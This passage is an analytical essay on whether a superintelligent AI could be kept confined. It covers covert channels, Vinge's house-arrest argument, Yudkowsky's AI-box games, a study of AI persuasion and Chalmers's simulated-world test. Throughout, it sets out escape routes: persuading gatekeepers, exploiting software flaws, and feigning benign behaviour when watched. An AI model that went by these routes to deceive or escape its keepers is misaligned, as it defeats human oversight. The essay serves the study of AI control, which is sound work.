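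It was also unclear whether anyone used covert channels outside a laboratory. According to Millen, a spy would have to plant a program to find the sensitive data, run a receiver at the same time, and keep both going for a long period without setting off an alarm. The question went unanswered for years because the subject was so sensitive, until Bob Morris answered "Yes" at a workshop. His answer is testimony that such attacks happened, but Millen gives no case or details, so it doesn't show how common they were.

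### Leaks through the processor itself

In listing the difficulties, Millen assumes that the sender is cooperating. An honest program can also leak information by accident, through what researchers call a side channel. Hook gives an example that Paul Kocher published in 1996. Some encryption programs use the secret key as an exponent. The usual method works through the key bit by bit and does an extra multiplication for each 1, so the running time depends on how many 1s the key contains.

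Modern processors add many opportunities for covert channels because they speed up work by storing information about what programs did recently. A cache keeps recently used data where the processor can reach it quickly, and a branch predictor records which branches a program usually takes. When two programs take turns on a processor, the first leaves traces in these components that can make the second run faster or slower. To prevent this, the operating system must either give each program its own part of each such component or clear the component between turns.

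In the mid-2010s researchers tested whether processors let an operating system close timing channels. They measured channels on several generations of x86 and ARM processors, the two main families, and tried the clearing operations that each family provided. At least one significant channel remained on every processor they studied, which implied that no operating system could close all timing channels on such hardware. Another team found that a program on some ARM processors could use the count of executed instructions to receive 1,100 bits per second, enough for a 256-bit key in a quarter of a second. The operating system could close that channel by giving each program a virtual counter, a small-scale version of Lipner's 1975 remedy.

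Researchers got much further in closing storage channels than timing channels. Crowell and colleagues describe HiStar, an operating system that labels even threads and virtual memory and so eliminates the obvious storage channels. Its model does not cover timing channels. The seL4 proofs also cover storage channels but not timing channels. Extending such a proof to timing channels requires processors that let the operating system separate or reset everything programs share, including components that manufacturers added purely for speed.

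On shared machines, the field mostly settled for limiting how many bits leak per second, and Schroeder de Witt's account suggests that this was still true in 2026. Such a limit protects a large database much better than a cryptographic key, which has far fewer bits to leak.

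## Can a mind that thinks a million times faster be held? Good, Drexler and Vinge

The researchers who measured covert channels assumed that an ordinary person had written the leaking program. During the same decades, a few writers asked how people could control a machine more capable than themselves, but they made little use of the security research. Vinge's 1993 essay, which argues that confinement would fail, lists thirty numbered sources, none of them on computer security.

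### Good's condition

Good's forecast of a last invention depended on the machine being docile enough to tell people how to control it. In the passage Vinge quotes, Good does not argue that the machine would be docile or describe what would happen if it were not.

The condition is also odd because owners have reason to trust a machine's instructions for controlling it only if the machine is docile, which is when they need those instructions least. To find out whether it is docile, they would have to judge a machine that, by Good's definition, surpasses them in every intellectual activity, presumably including pretending to be docile.

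Good's sentence covers only the first such machine, which he predicted would design a better one. Even honest instructions from the first machine would have to work on successors that did not yet exist.

Vinge complained that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but not pursued its most disturbing consequences. He thought the machine Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison omits an important difference, since rabbits did not design us. Vinge acknowledged this later in the essay, writing that people are the initiators and are free to set initial conditions.

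In his 2003 notes for a reprint of the essay, Vinge (2013), in *Technological Singularity*, reported that he had reread Good's paper and found it more insightful than the famous quotation. Good had speculated that a human-machine symbiosis might come before the ultraintelligent machine. That might give people more time to prepare, but they would still need a way to control the machine that followed.

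### What did Drexler want to seal?

Vinge presented his case against confinement as a reply to Drexler. He wrote that Drexler, in *Engines of Creation*, argued that we can "embed such transhuman devices in rules or physical confinement" and so examine and use their results safely. Yampolskiy gave Drexler similar credit in 2012. But the chapters where Drexler discusses sealed containers and the control of AI only weakly support this reading.

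The sealed containers belong to Drexler's plan for nanotechnology. He expected engineers to build assemblers, molecular machines that follow a program to build objects out of individual atoms. Some would be replicators, able to copy themselves, and he wanted people to be able to experiment with these without letting any escape. In chapter 11 he proposed the sealed assembler laboratory, a device the size of a thumb that plugs into a computer. The work space at its centre is no wider than a human hair but has room for millions of assemblers. It is surrounded by layers of sensors, a small incendiary charge, and a diamond shell strong enough to contain the burning charge. Any breach sets off the charge, which destroys everything in the work space.

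The user directs the assemblers from the computer and sees the results on a screen, so information passes in and out while the assemblers and everything they build stay inside. This is nearly the reverse of Lampson's problem, which is to keep information from getting out.

A seal like this would not confine an AI, because the program and its advice are both information and could leave by the same connection as the results. Drexler recognized this difference when he wrote that nobody could verify a worldwide ban on these technologies because dangerous replicators would be microscopic and AI software would be intangible.

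The sealed laboratory is, however, stricter in one respect than most proposals for confining AI, because nobody can open it without destroying the contents. Nothing inside could gain by persuading the owner to open it. Useful designs would undergo a public safety review, and people outside would then build them with limited assemblers, which make only what their programs specify. An intelligent occupant would therefore have to get a harmful design past the reviewers.

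Vinge's summary fits this arrangement closely. Limited assemblers have rules built into them, the sealed laboratory is physical confinement, and the public review is an examination of results before use. Vinge cited the book without a page number, so he may have had another passage in mind, but it seems likely that he applied Drexler's plan for nanotechnology to AI. In the magazine version of the essay, *Technological Singularity* (Vinge 1993), he leaves the rules out of this summary and writes only that Drexler argues we can confine such devices. That wording makes Drexler's plan look even more like a proposal for boxing an AI.

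For AI itself, Drexler relied mainly on other safeguards. His chapter on machine intelligence ends by warning that AI could pose a grave threat. In chapter 12 he responds by recommending that the democracies keep their technological lead, develop trustworthy institutions with checks and balances, and use the time to build "active shields", automated defences that work somewhat like an immune system. He preferred these to walls, which he thought could stop small replicators but not "large-scale, organized malice".

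He also suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems, which is closer to the problem of confinement. He supported this by analogy with institutions, such as courts, that restrain the power of other institutions. He did not describe how one AI would restrain another.

### Where the million comes from

Drexler gave what he called a crude estimate of how fast such machines might think. The synapses that connect nerve cells respond in thousandths of a second, and the experimental electronic switches of his day responded a hundred million times faster. Nerve signals travel at under a hundred metres per second, and electronic signals travel about a million times faster. Because signal travel time would limit the whole device, Drexler used the smaller ratio and concluded that a brainlike electronic machine would work about a million times faster than a brain.

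Drexler then imagined such a machine as a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, drawing fifteen megawatts and cooled by a torrent of water. Every ten seconds it would do as much design work as an engineer does in a year of eight-hour days. He was plainly not describing a confined machine, since optical fibres carrying as much data as a million television channels would link it to other AI systems, engineering simulators, and assemblers that build its designs for testing.

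Vinge used the same factor of a million, introduced with a casual "say" and no source.

### Vinge's house arrest

Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves as the confined machine. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. You are confined to your house and have only limited data access to your masters outside.
2. Your masters think a million times more slowly than you do.
3. Over a period of years, as you experience them, you could come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free.
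4. A machine that thinks as well as a person, but a million times faster, would be in your position.
5. Physical confinement of such a machine is therefore impractical.

Vinge left the fourth step implicit. He put "helpful advice" in quotation marks and did not say what the advice might be. His word "incidentally" suggests that the advice would appear to serve the masters' purposes, and perhaps actually serve them, while also leading to the prisoner's release.

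The prisoner in this story is no smarter than the jailers and only has more time to think. Vinge called this kind of superintelligence "weak superhumanity". "Strong superhumanity" would be more than a sped-up human-equivalent mind, though he found it hard to say what it would be like. He illustrated the difference with a dog's mind, which he doubted would reach any human insight in a thousand years, even if run at very high speed. Chalmers later drew a similar line between a speed explosion and an intelligence explosion.

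Vinge gave no separate argument that a strongly superhuman mind would escape. Presumably he thought it could do anything a fast human could, and more. This follows if the stronger mind is also fast. A mind that was smarter than ours but no faster would not have the prisoner's extra years to think, and its keepers would have to worry only about its ability.

The dog example also weakens the third step. If extra time won't take a dog beyond the limits of a dog's mind, it won't take a human-level mind beyond human limits either. The argument therefore works only if a human could find a way to escape, given enough time. There may well be one, since the jailers are only human too. But the thought experiment doesn't justify Vinge's "little doubt" that the prisoner would succeed.

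The magazine version and the later reprint replace "helpful advice" with "a way to escape", which changes what the argument assumes. Advice frees the prisoner only if somebody outside acts on it, but a way to escape could also be a flaw in the walls.

### How much could the prisoner send?

A faster mind gets more time to think, but its connection to the outside carries no more than before. Let *S* be the number of times faster the prisoner thinks than the keepers, and let *C* be the capacity of the line in bits per second, measured outside. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so

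bits sent per subjective year = *C* × 31.6 million / *S*.

Suppose the line carries 100 bits per second, the rate above which the Pentagon called a covert channel's bandwidth high. That is slow, but Vinge wrote elsewhere in the essay that a direct link into the brain at the same rate would be of great use to stroke victims. For a mind running a million times faster, a subjective year lasts about 32 seconds outside. The line carries about 3,200 bits in that time, so at eight bits per character the prisoner can send one short paragraph per subjective year.

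| Time outside | Time for the prisoner | Text sent at 100 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| 32 seconds | 1 year | about 400 characters |
| 1 minute | 1.9 years | 750 characters |
| 8 hours | about 910 years | 360,000 characters |
| 3 weeks | about 57,500 years | about 23 million characters |

The last row is there because Vinge remarked that a weakly superhuman entity "would probably burn out in a few weeks of outside time." He did not explain the remark. If he meant that a human-like mind would break down after so much subjective time, its keepers could outlast it by refusing to read its output for a month, though they would then get nothing from it.

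The column for text would be the same if the prisoner thought at normal speed. Making the prisoner think ten times faster does not change how many bits reach the keepers in a given week, but it cuts the number the prisoner can send in each subjective year to a tenth. The prisoner gains time to choose each message well, and could spend a subjective year drafting every paragraph.

However many messages the prisoner drafts, it can only find out what persuades a particular keeper by sending one and seeing how the keeper reacts. If the keeper takes a minute to read and answer each message, the prisoner waits what feels like almost two years for every reply and gets 480 replies in an eight-hour shift. A prisoner who thought at human speed and answered at once could have nearly as many exchanges.

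A mind that thinks a million times faster than its keeper resembles a chess player who has two years for each move against an opponent who has one minute. The advantage would be enormous in chess, because both players can see the whole board. It would be smaller in a game that depends on hidden facts, such as how suspicious the keeper is or what the keeper's employer will allow. The mind could spend the two years preparing a reply to every answer the keeper might give, but it still would not know which one the keeper will give.

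The speed of the incoming line also matters. At 100 bits per second, a book of 500,000 characters takes about eleven hours to arrive, which is nearly 1,300 years for the prisoner. If the keepers load a whole library into the machine before starting it, the prisoner doesn't have to wait and can study human behaviour for centuries of its own time before sending a word. Vinge's "limited data access" could describe either case.

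### What the argument assumes about the keepers

The prisoner's advice can free it only if somebody acts on it without seeing where it leads. Vinge's masters think slowly, but they decide when to act. They can spend a month checking a proposal or ask a second group of experts, and the prisoner cannot make them hurry, however many years it experiences in the meantime.

How well people can check the machine's output depends partly on how much of it they receive. In an hour, Drexler's machine would do 360 years of an engineer's work, and no team could review all of that as fast as the machine produced it. A line of 100 bits per second would let out only about twenty pages in that hour. People can read twenty pages but may still fail to understand them, since checking a short design can take far longer than reading it. A narrow line therefore reduces the amount people have to check but does little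 to make it easier to understand.

A machine might also lack the thorough knowledge of people that readers give the prisoner when they imagine themselves under house arrest. Drexler distinguished technical AI, which deals with the physical world, from social AI, which deals with human minds. He thought an advanced automated engineer might be easier to build than a machine that could pass for human in conversation. A purely technical AI running a million times faster than its keepers could be a superb engineer but have little idea how to influence them. Drexler expected some systems eventually to have both abilities.

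Vinge also did not argue that a confined machine would want to escape. Readers assume it would because a person under house arrest usually wants to leave. Whether people can resist such a prisoner depends partly on the people, and Yudkowsky later tried to test this with role-playing games.

The prisoner could also try to escape without a human listener, by looking for a flaw in the software that restricts it. Its speed is a much greater advantage here, because the software responds at the speed of a computer and the prisoner doesn't have to wait years for each response. If a guard takes ten seconds to respond to an alarm, that is almost four months for the prisoner, so the keepers would need safeguards that act automatically.

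The keepers can also limit the speed advantage, because they own the hardware. Vinge's argument depends on their leaving the machine running while they think, but they could stop it after each answer and restart it with the next question. At a million-fold speed, an hour of the prisoner's thought takes 3.6 milliseconds, so they could allow only an hour for each question, and the prisoner would have no spare years for planning. However, an hour might be too little for the questions that made a fast machine worth building, and every extension gives the prisoner more time for other plans, with each second of running time adding more than eleven days.

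Drexler suggested that AI systems could control other AI systems, which would remove the speed gap in another way. Guards running at the prisoner's speed could read its messages and respond to alarms without giving it years to prepare. He observed that in successful defences, from immune systems to police forces, the two sides are broadly similar, so the attacker has no obvious advantage. Vinge's masters, who think far more slowly than their prisoner, lack this similarity. But the keepers would have to trust the AI guards, and guards a million times faster than people would themselves be weakly superhuman. The keepers would again face Good's problem of telling whether such a machine is really docile.

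### Rules built into the mind

Vinge treated built-in rules, such as the laws Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots to keep them safe and obedient, as a second form of confinement, and he argued against them on different grounds. He thought that rules strict enough to be safe would make a device clearly less able than versions without them, and that human competition would then favour the more dangerous versions. He did not claim that a superintelligence would find a way around the rules.

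This argument is about what people will choose to build, so it could be correct even if every machine with rules were useful and behaved perfectly. Vinge called the Asimov dream a wonderful one and imagined a willing slave with a thousand times its owner's capabilities, which could satisfy every safe wish and still have 99.9 per cent of its time free. Such a machine would be immensely valuable, and would be at a disadvantage only against a machine without rules.

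The argument assumes that safety reduces ability and that competitors will not accept the reduction. Vinge gave no example to support the first assumption. For the second, he relied on his claim about bans, that the economic, military and even artistic advantages of automation are so compelling that forbidding an advance only ensures that someone else will get it first. If this is right, the same pressure applies to physical confinement, because a machine with a slow connection is less useful than one with a fast connection. Vinge did not extend the argument to confinement, although Yudkowsky and Soares later made a similar argument.

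Drexler agreed that bans would give others the lead, but he was more hopeful. He thought a group that was comfortably ahead could take the time to be careful, while one that feared losing might panic. He calculated that engineering systems a million times faster than people could make a million years' progress in one year, so a group with a lead like that could give up a lot of speed for safety.

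The value of a lead depends on the size of the handicap. Suppose the safe machine runs at a tenth of the speed of an unrestricted one, and a rival starts an unrestricted machine a year later. The rival will match the leader's total work in about 41 days. If the rival starts only a day later, it will catch up in less than three hours. A lead therefore postpones the competition that Vinge feared, and the leader has to use the interval to make the rival's machine less dangerous. Drexler's active shields were meant to do this.

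In his 2003 notes, Vinge said the outlook depended on how quickly the transition to superhuman control happened. In what he called a hard takeoff, it would take a few hundred hours, which he thought would be very hard to plan for. He thought the most nightmarish form would be an arms race between two states, in which people surrender their judgement to machines during the last few hours. A soft takeoff would take decades or longer, and he thought it would be much easier to plan for and experiment with carefully. He did not revise what he had written about confinement.

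## Can the human at the terminal be relied on to keep it confined?

Vinge's prisoner needed somebody outside to act on its "helpful advice". Yudkowsky centred his case against confinement on that person. He argued that "Humans are not secure", so it doesn't matter how well engineers secure the machine when somebody still has to read what it writes.

Yudkowsky was answering people who proposed to build an AI and keep it confined until it convinced them that it was friendly, as he described in a mailing-list message, *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002). This plan needs a gatekeeper whom the AI can persuade, because one who always refused would never release even a friendly AI. But if she would agree given good enough evidence, she faces Good's problem of telling a docile machine from one that only pretends to be docile. She might give in against her own judgement, or judge as carefully as she can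 and still be wrong.

### The AI-box games

People told Yudkowsky that they could always refuse to let an AI out. He offered to test this in a private text chat, with him playing the AI and the other person playing the gatekeeper. They would talk for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay a small sum if the gatekeeper hadn't released him by the end.

Nathan Russell played the gatekeeper in March 2002 for $10, and David McFadzean in July for $20. Both released Yudkowsky. In a later essay, *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!*, Yudkowsky reported three more games, played after people began offering him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into a release. He won the first and lost the other two, which brought the total to three releases in five games. He then stopped because he didn't like the person he turned into when he started to lose.

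The first two games had no agreed rules except secrecy and the two-hour minimum. Yudkowsky wrote fuller rules after the second, and said that he had kept to the AI player's side of them voluntarily in both:

- The AI player may say anything within the story but may not offer or threaten anything real.
- Only a voluntary release counts. Tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words does not.
- The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time, but may refuse for any reason or none, and may drop out of character.
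- The gatekeeper alone has the power to release the AI, and may not consult friends.
- The AI player decides the result of any test that the gatekeeper runs on the AI within the story.
- The gatekeeper has the final word in disputes about the rules.
- Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome, unless both agree.

Some of these rules make release easier than it would be under sensible confinement. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. If he demands a cure for cancer, he has to accept that the AI has supplied one.

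Other rules make the games harder for the AI to win. A gatekeeper who accepts a blueprint for a nanotechnology factory still wins as long as he never decides to let the AI go, even though a real AI could obviously use such a factory to escape. The games therefore leave out the danger in Yudkowsky and Soares's example of Alice, who never gives the AI more access but carries out its instructions.

### What can five secret games show?

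A subscriber to the mailing list called the protocol ridiculous and asked what it would prove. Yudkowsky answered that people kept saying they couldn't imagine anything an AI could say that would persuade them, and he wanted to show they were wrong. Even one release does much to show this. McFadzean knew that Russell had let the AI out, but he said this proved nothing and that he was still convinced nobody could persuade him, and then he let it out too. Like him, other people are usually confident because they have looked for an argument that would persuade them and haven't found one, which, as Yudkowsky points out, shows only that the search has failed so far.

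The games are much weaker evidence of how often gatekeepers would fail. Even if the five players were a random sample of possible gatekeepers, three releases would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 per cent. The sample was far from random. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who advocated confinement and could not imagine being persuaded. The money tempted him to relax this policy for the last three, who he thought were merely curious.

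Both players with $10 or $20 at stake released the AI, while only one of the three with thousands at stake did. People may stop giving in when they have enough money at stake, but the pattern could easily be luck. If three of the five players were going to give in whatever the stakes, there would be a three in ten chance that both low-stakes players were among them.

The gatekeepers may also have had reasons outside the role-play to release the AI. Someone who wants the public to take AI risk seriously might think a release would make a useful headline. The rules forbid the AI player to appeal to such reasons, and Yudkowsky says he did not bribe anyone or otherwise violate the spirit of the test. Outsiders cannot check this because the transcripts remain secret.

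Yudkowsky explained in July 2002 that he kept the transcripts secret because he expected anyone who read one to say "I wouldn't have been convinced by that" and go on believing that it couldn't happen to them. He also didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password", a reference to the password that gives complete control of a computer. The first reason is a fair prediction of how people judge other people's mistakes, but secrecy also prevents anyone from learning what went wrong and training gatekeepers to avoid it. Hal Finney, a reader of Yudkowsky's page, suggested a partial remedy in which outsiders would question the gatekeeper in public before the game to judge how firmly he is committed.

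The other big dispute is about whether the game is realistic. Nothing happens in the world when a player types that the AI is free, and a gatekeeper who feared for his life might be much harder to persuade. Defenders can reply that the missing stakes also make it easier to refuse. The game's AI has nothing real to offer, and the gatekeeper earns money by refusing, whereas a confined superintelligence might actually have the cure for cancer. It would also be more capable than Yudkowsky and have more than a few hours. I find both arguments reasonable, but we can't weigh one against the other from five games.

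The two refusals are also evidence, since both people said no for a whole game to an opponent who, by his own account, made a desperate effort. An employer could look for equally stubborn gatekeepers, though stubbornness alone wouldn't help them recognise a friendly AI.

Other people have played since, and *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* recounts another release. Such accounts can't establish how often Gatekeepers release the AI either, because players choose which games to write about. Yudkowsky calls his own results "strictly anecdotal evidence".

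### How persuasive are current AI systems?

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured persuasion by actual AI systems in four experiments, with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

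The human persuaders ranged from random online workers to debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The researchers later coached 43 of them with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place.

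| Human persuaders | Shift they produced, compared with control | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

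The last lead comes from a comparison within the second experiment. Calculated the same way, the AI's lead over the uncoached debaters was 6.0 points. Coaching therefore seems to have narrowed the gap, although the debaters' own improvement was too small to distinguish from chance. No human's estimated effect exceeded the AI's average.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence and the canvassers by about 7.

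The AI's lead seems to have come from how much it wrote. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost at once, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to roughly human length and speed, its lead disappeared, and it persuaded about as well as the coached debaters, who were very good. This counts against reading the results as an early sign that an AI could find words no one can resist.

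Keepers also can't assume that a less capable system will be a poor persuader. In *Oxford researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*, the Oxford Internet Institute describes an earlier study with nearly 77,000 participants, which found that further training could make very small models as persuasive as massive ones.

### From strangers to a forewarned gatekeeper

Shifting someone's view of a policy by 13 points is very different from getting a trained employee to break a rule. The participants had no duty to resist, were not told to be suspicious, and risked nothing by changing their minds. The donors gave up only pennies. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the worry that AI systems might sway the people who audit them, but their experiments did not include auditors, and they tested training for the persuaders rather than for the people being persuaded.

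Some of their results bear on gatekeepers. Among participants who started out opposed to a proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the different groups of human persuaders. Initial disagreement is therefore weak protection, at least on questions of policy. The AI's lead over human persuaders was smaller among participants who were fairly well informed about the issue, but it was still 5.4 points, against 7.0 among the less informed. A gatekeeper would also know that she was talking to an AI. The researchers cite earlier work in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive, although a label is a much milder warning than being told that the writer may want to manipulate you.

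Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense of whether a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were inaccurate. This matters most for a gatekeeper who is honestly trying to judge whether the AI is safe, since she may have no better way to check its claims.

An average effect can also understate the danger, because a gatekeeper has to resist every time. Suppose the AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of persuading her to let it out in each conversation, and the conversations are independent. After a thousand conversations, or four per working day for a year, the chance that it has succeeded at least once is 63 per cent. Real conversations wouldn't be independent, because a gatekeeper who has resisted a hundred times may be hard to persuade, or the AI may have been learning about her.

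Slowing the line would help somewhat. When the researchers held the AI to human pace, it sent about 55 words every 92 seconds. At six characters a word, that is less than 30 bits per second, under a third of the Orange Book's threshold for a high bandwidth. Even at that rate, the AI was still as persuasive as a coached debater.

A compulsory delay looks more promising. When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, they could detect no effect on a new donation. If a gatekeeper had to stop talking to the AI and wait before acting, much of its influence might fade. The study doesn't show how quickly the effect fades, so we don't know whether a week would be enough. The researchers also didn't test whether repeated conversations sustain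 the effect.

Keepers can also divide the decision among several people, a variant of his game that Yudkowsky suggested but left for others to try. Suppose the AI has a 60 per cent chance of persuading each of three gatekeepers, independently. Its chance of release is about 22 per cent if all three must agree, but about 94 per cent if any one of them can release it alone. Requiring agreement helps less when the gatekeepers share blind spots, because an argument that persuades one is likely to persuade the rest.

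Delays and committees work best against a gatekeeper's moment of weakness. They help less when a group considers the evidence calmly for months and reaches the wrong conclusion, because its members still need a way to tell a friendly AI from one that imitates friendliness well.

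## Why did Chalmers call a leakproof singularity impossible or pointless?

A gatekeeper who judges a confined AI by talking to it gives it the chance to persuade her. Chalmers considered a plan without such conversations, in which the keepers would build the AI inside a simulated world, watch how it behaves there, and give it access to our world only if it proved benign. He called the ideal version of this plan the leakproof singularity. He concluded that nobody could achieve it, but still recommended a weaker version.

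Chalmers classed the plan as an external constraint, one that governs the relations between an AI and people. Internal constraints shape the AI itself, for example by giving it values like ours. He wanted both, since even people who had designed a system to be benign would want to check that it was before releasing it.

### A world with no red pills

An AI with a robot body would share our physical environment, where it might compete with us for space and energy and could physically harm us. An AI in a virtual world could act freely there without acting directly on our world. Its keepers could put it in many different environments and examine both its behaviour and the processing that produces it.

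The designers of the virtual world would write its laws so that nothing its inhabitants do can open a way out. Chalmers called this rule "no red pills", after the pill people take to leave a simulated world in the film *The Matrix*.

Chalmers had been more hopeful about a leakproof singularity a year earlier, in a talk at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. According to Wood (2009), in *The Leakproof Singularity and Simulation*, he argued that evolution inside a simulated world was the most plausible and the safest route to AI++. He gave four rules: create AI in simulated worlds, no red pills, no external input, and go slow. The keepers could observe the inhabitants, but the inhabitants could not detect how the keepers reacted. But within three days a reader of Wood's blog wrote that a simulation that never let any information out would be pointless, and attributed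 the point to Chalmers himself.

### From watching to letting it out

Spelled out as premises, the objection in the 2010 paper is this:

1. An AI that is useful or interesting to us must have some effect on us.
2. At the very least, we must be able to observe it.
3. When we observe a virtual world, information passes from it into ours and affects us.
4. The AI's creators can give it greater access to our world, for example by connecting it to the internet, and what they observe can influence whether they do.
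5. A superintelligence that understands human psychology can work out what to show or tell them so that they grant access.
6. Therefore, if such a superintelligence wants to leave and people are observing it, it almost certainly will.

The first three premises are enough to show that a simulation is pointless if nobody looks at it and isn't leakproof if somebody does. These premises don't involve intelligence, and the danger comes entirely from premises 4 and 5. The first three apply equally to a simulation of tomorrow's weather, which is useless if nobody reads the forecast and leaks information if somebody does.

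Chalmers supported those two claims mainly by describing what an AI might say. An AI+ that knew about us could talk about curing diseases and ending poverty, and about the people who would die in the coming days and months if it weren't released. He thought persuading us would be straightforward for an AI++, because it could reverse-engineer human psychology and work out which messages would get it released. The only experiments he cited were Yudkowsky's role-playing games. He added that an AI++ wouldn't need to converse with us. If it had read human texts, it could model its observers well enough to behave, in its own world, in ways that would make them let it out.

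### Does a leak of information mean an escape?

In this argument, "leak" means information getting out in premise 3, as in Lampson's problem, but the system itself getting out in the conclusion. The first doesn't entail the second, because somebody has to decide to release the system, and how much effect the information can have depends on how they make that decision.

Suppose the keepers study the simulation purely for science and have agreed never to release anything from it. Information leaks every day and the system stays where it is, unless it can change their minds. (What they learn might still lead them to do something harmful themselves, as in the example of Alice.)

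The plan Chalmers described is meant to release systems that look benign, so limiting the channel's capacity doesn't prevent escape. Even if the keepers reduce their observations to a single bit, a verdict of "benign" or "not benign", that bit is enough for a system to get out, because its release depends on the verdict.

The plan therefore depends on how well the test separates benign systems from the others. Suppose the keepers examine 1,000 systems, of which 100 are benign, and their test passes every benign system and one in twenty of the others. They release 145 systems, of which 45 (31 per cent) are not benign. If the others can imitate a benign system perfectly, all 1,000 pass, and 90 per cent of the released systems are not benign, the same share the keepers would expect if they released systems at random.

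But a system has a reason to imitate only if it suspects that somebody is watching and that something depends on the result, so it matters what the inhabitants can find out.

### Keeping information from leaking in

Wood quotes Chalmers as saying in his 2009 talk that "the key to controllable singularity is preventing information from leaking in". The paper still treats this as necessary for any hope of a leakproof singularity. The keepers should not communicate with the systems directly or give them access to information about us. The models behind today's chatbots fail this condition from the start, because they learn from huge amounts of human writing.

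Chalmers wanted to keep the AI ignorant of the outside world so that it would lack the means to manipulate its keepers. Ignorance would also make the test more reliable, because a system that has never thought of observers won't change its behavior for them. The argument applies only to a superintelligence that wants to get out, and ignorance might even remove that wish, since an AI that has no idea of an outside, and whose goals all concern its own world, has no obvious reason to leave.

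The design of the virtual world will always hold some clues about its designers. Chalmers advised the keepers to minimise quirks and any hint that the world has designers. He imagined an "unintelligent design" movement among the inhabitants, which would search their world for evidence of its creators' weaknesses. He thought an AI++ might well find hints that the keepers believed they had removed.

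A commenter on Wood's post pointed out that ordinary programs have often detected that they were running on a simulated computer. The commenter also expected that a virtual world capable of growing an AI would need constant data and adjustment from its staff, each of which would let in more information.

Yudkowsky argues in his 2008 short story *That Alien Message* that a superintelligence could infer a great deal from such traces. In the story, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that delivers one bit per second to an Earth where people as intelligent as Einstein are common. After about a month and a half, people have 4,194,304 bits, which form a single picture of another universe. They spend ten years analysing it before the next picture arrives, and after a few more pictures they have worked out much of that universe's physics. Yudkowsky comments that people learn far less from data than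 is theoretically possible. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability.

He also claimed that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame. A computational physicist who blogs as titotal disputed this. A gentle breeze pushes an apple billions of times harder than a second apple half a metre away attracts it, so no webcam could pick up the attraction. Two apples falling side by side don't visibly approach each other, which looks like evidence that masses do not attract if the viewer doesn't know about the Earth. Further frames would soon add almost nothing. titotal then revealed that the apple and grass illustrating the post were computer graphics, made with software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's. An inhabitant of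 a simulation can learn its programmed rules, but the programmers' own physics may be quite different.

Yudkowsky and titotal disagree less than they seem to. Yudkowsky grants that a bit carries no information about a quantity it isn't correlated with, and titotal grants that a real AI would have far more data than a few frames. Confinement depends on whether features of the virtual world correlate with facts about the keepers, which the keepers can partly control. For instance, if they chose the world's physical constants at random, the values would reveal nothing about their tastes.

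The keepers' purpose is harder to hide. A world built to test whether its inhabitants are benign has to give them opportunities to behave badly, and an inhabitant might notice that these come up oddly often. So titotal's objection is strong on the physics of the outside world but weaker on the keepers' intentions, which matter more here. Still, an inhabitant could guess that it is being tested and be far from knowing what will persuade a particular committee.

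Chalmers suggested that even an AI++ with no hints at all might devise exit strategies because designers of some kind might exist. This is the weakest part of his case, because without evidence an inhabitant can imagine designers who would reward any given behaviour and others who would punish it. If one policy does stand out, it is probably to behave well in case somebody is watching. That policy is harmless while it lasts, but it would make the test unreliable.

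Keeping the AI ignorant has drawbacks too. Chalmers wanted an AI with non-human origins to value human survival and obey human commands. If it has never heard of humans, its keepers can't observe how it treats humans. They can only observe how it treats the other inhabitants of its world and hope that it would treat humans the same way. Another of Wood's commenters, Martin Budden, worried that an intelligence that evolved without contact might be too alien to deal with and would probably regard us as its jailers.

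### What changes between AI+ and AI++?

Chalmers thought that confining an AI++ to a virtual world might be hopeless but that the prospects were better with early AI and AI+. Yet his argument also gives an AI+ powers of persuasion, so the difference is one of degree. AI+ ranges from a system slightly more intelligent than the most intelligent human to one just short of AI++. His hope applies to the lower part of that range, and he expected confinement to give the keepers "at least an initial period" of safe observation.

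The mouse comparison in the definition of AI++ doesn't specify which abilities have grown so much. Earlier in the paper, Chalmers writes that programming ability might explode without a matching increase in the ability to solve social problems. He suspects that enough abilities would rise together to make the explosion interesting, but premise 5 needs a much stronger claim.

His own formal terms show what is missing. Let *G*(*a*) be the ability of a system *a* to design other systems, and let *H*(*a*) be its ability to influence people. In his vocabulary, *G* loosely tracks *H* if

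for every level *y* there is a level *x* such that every system *a* with *G*(*a*) > *x* has *H*(*a*) > *y*.

If this is true, and *y* is the skill needed to win over a certain group of keepers, then some level of design ability guarantees *y*. But the condition doesn't specify how high that level is, and a system might count as AI++ long before reaching it. There may also be no sufficient *y*, since no amount of skill will influence keepers who never look.

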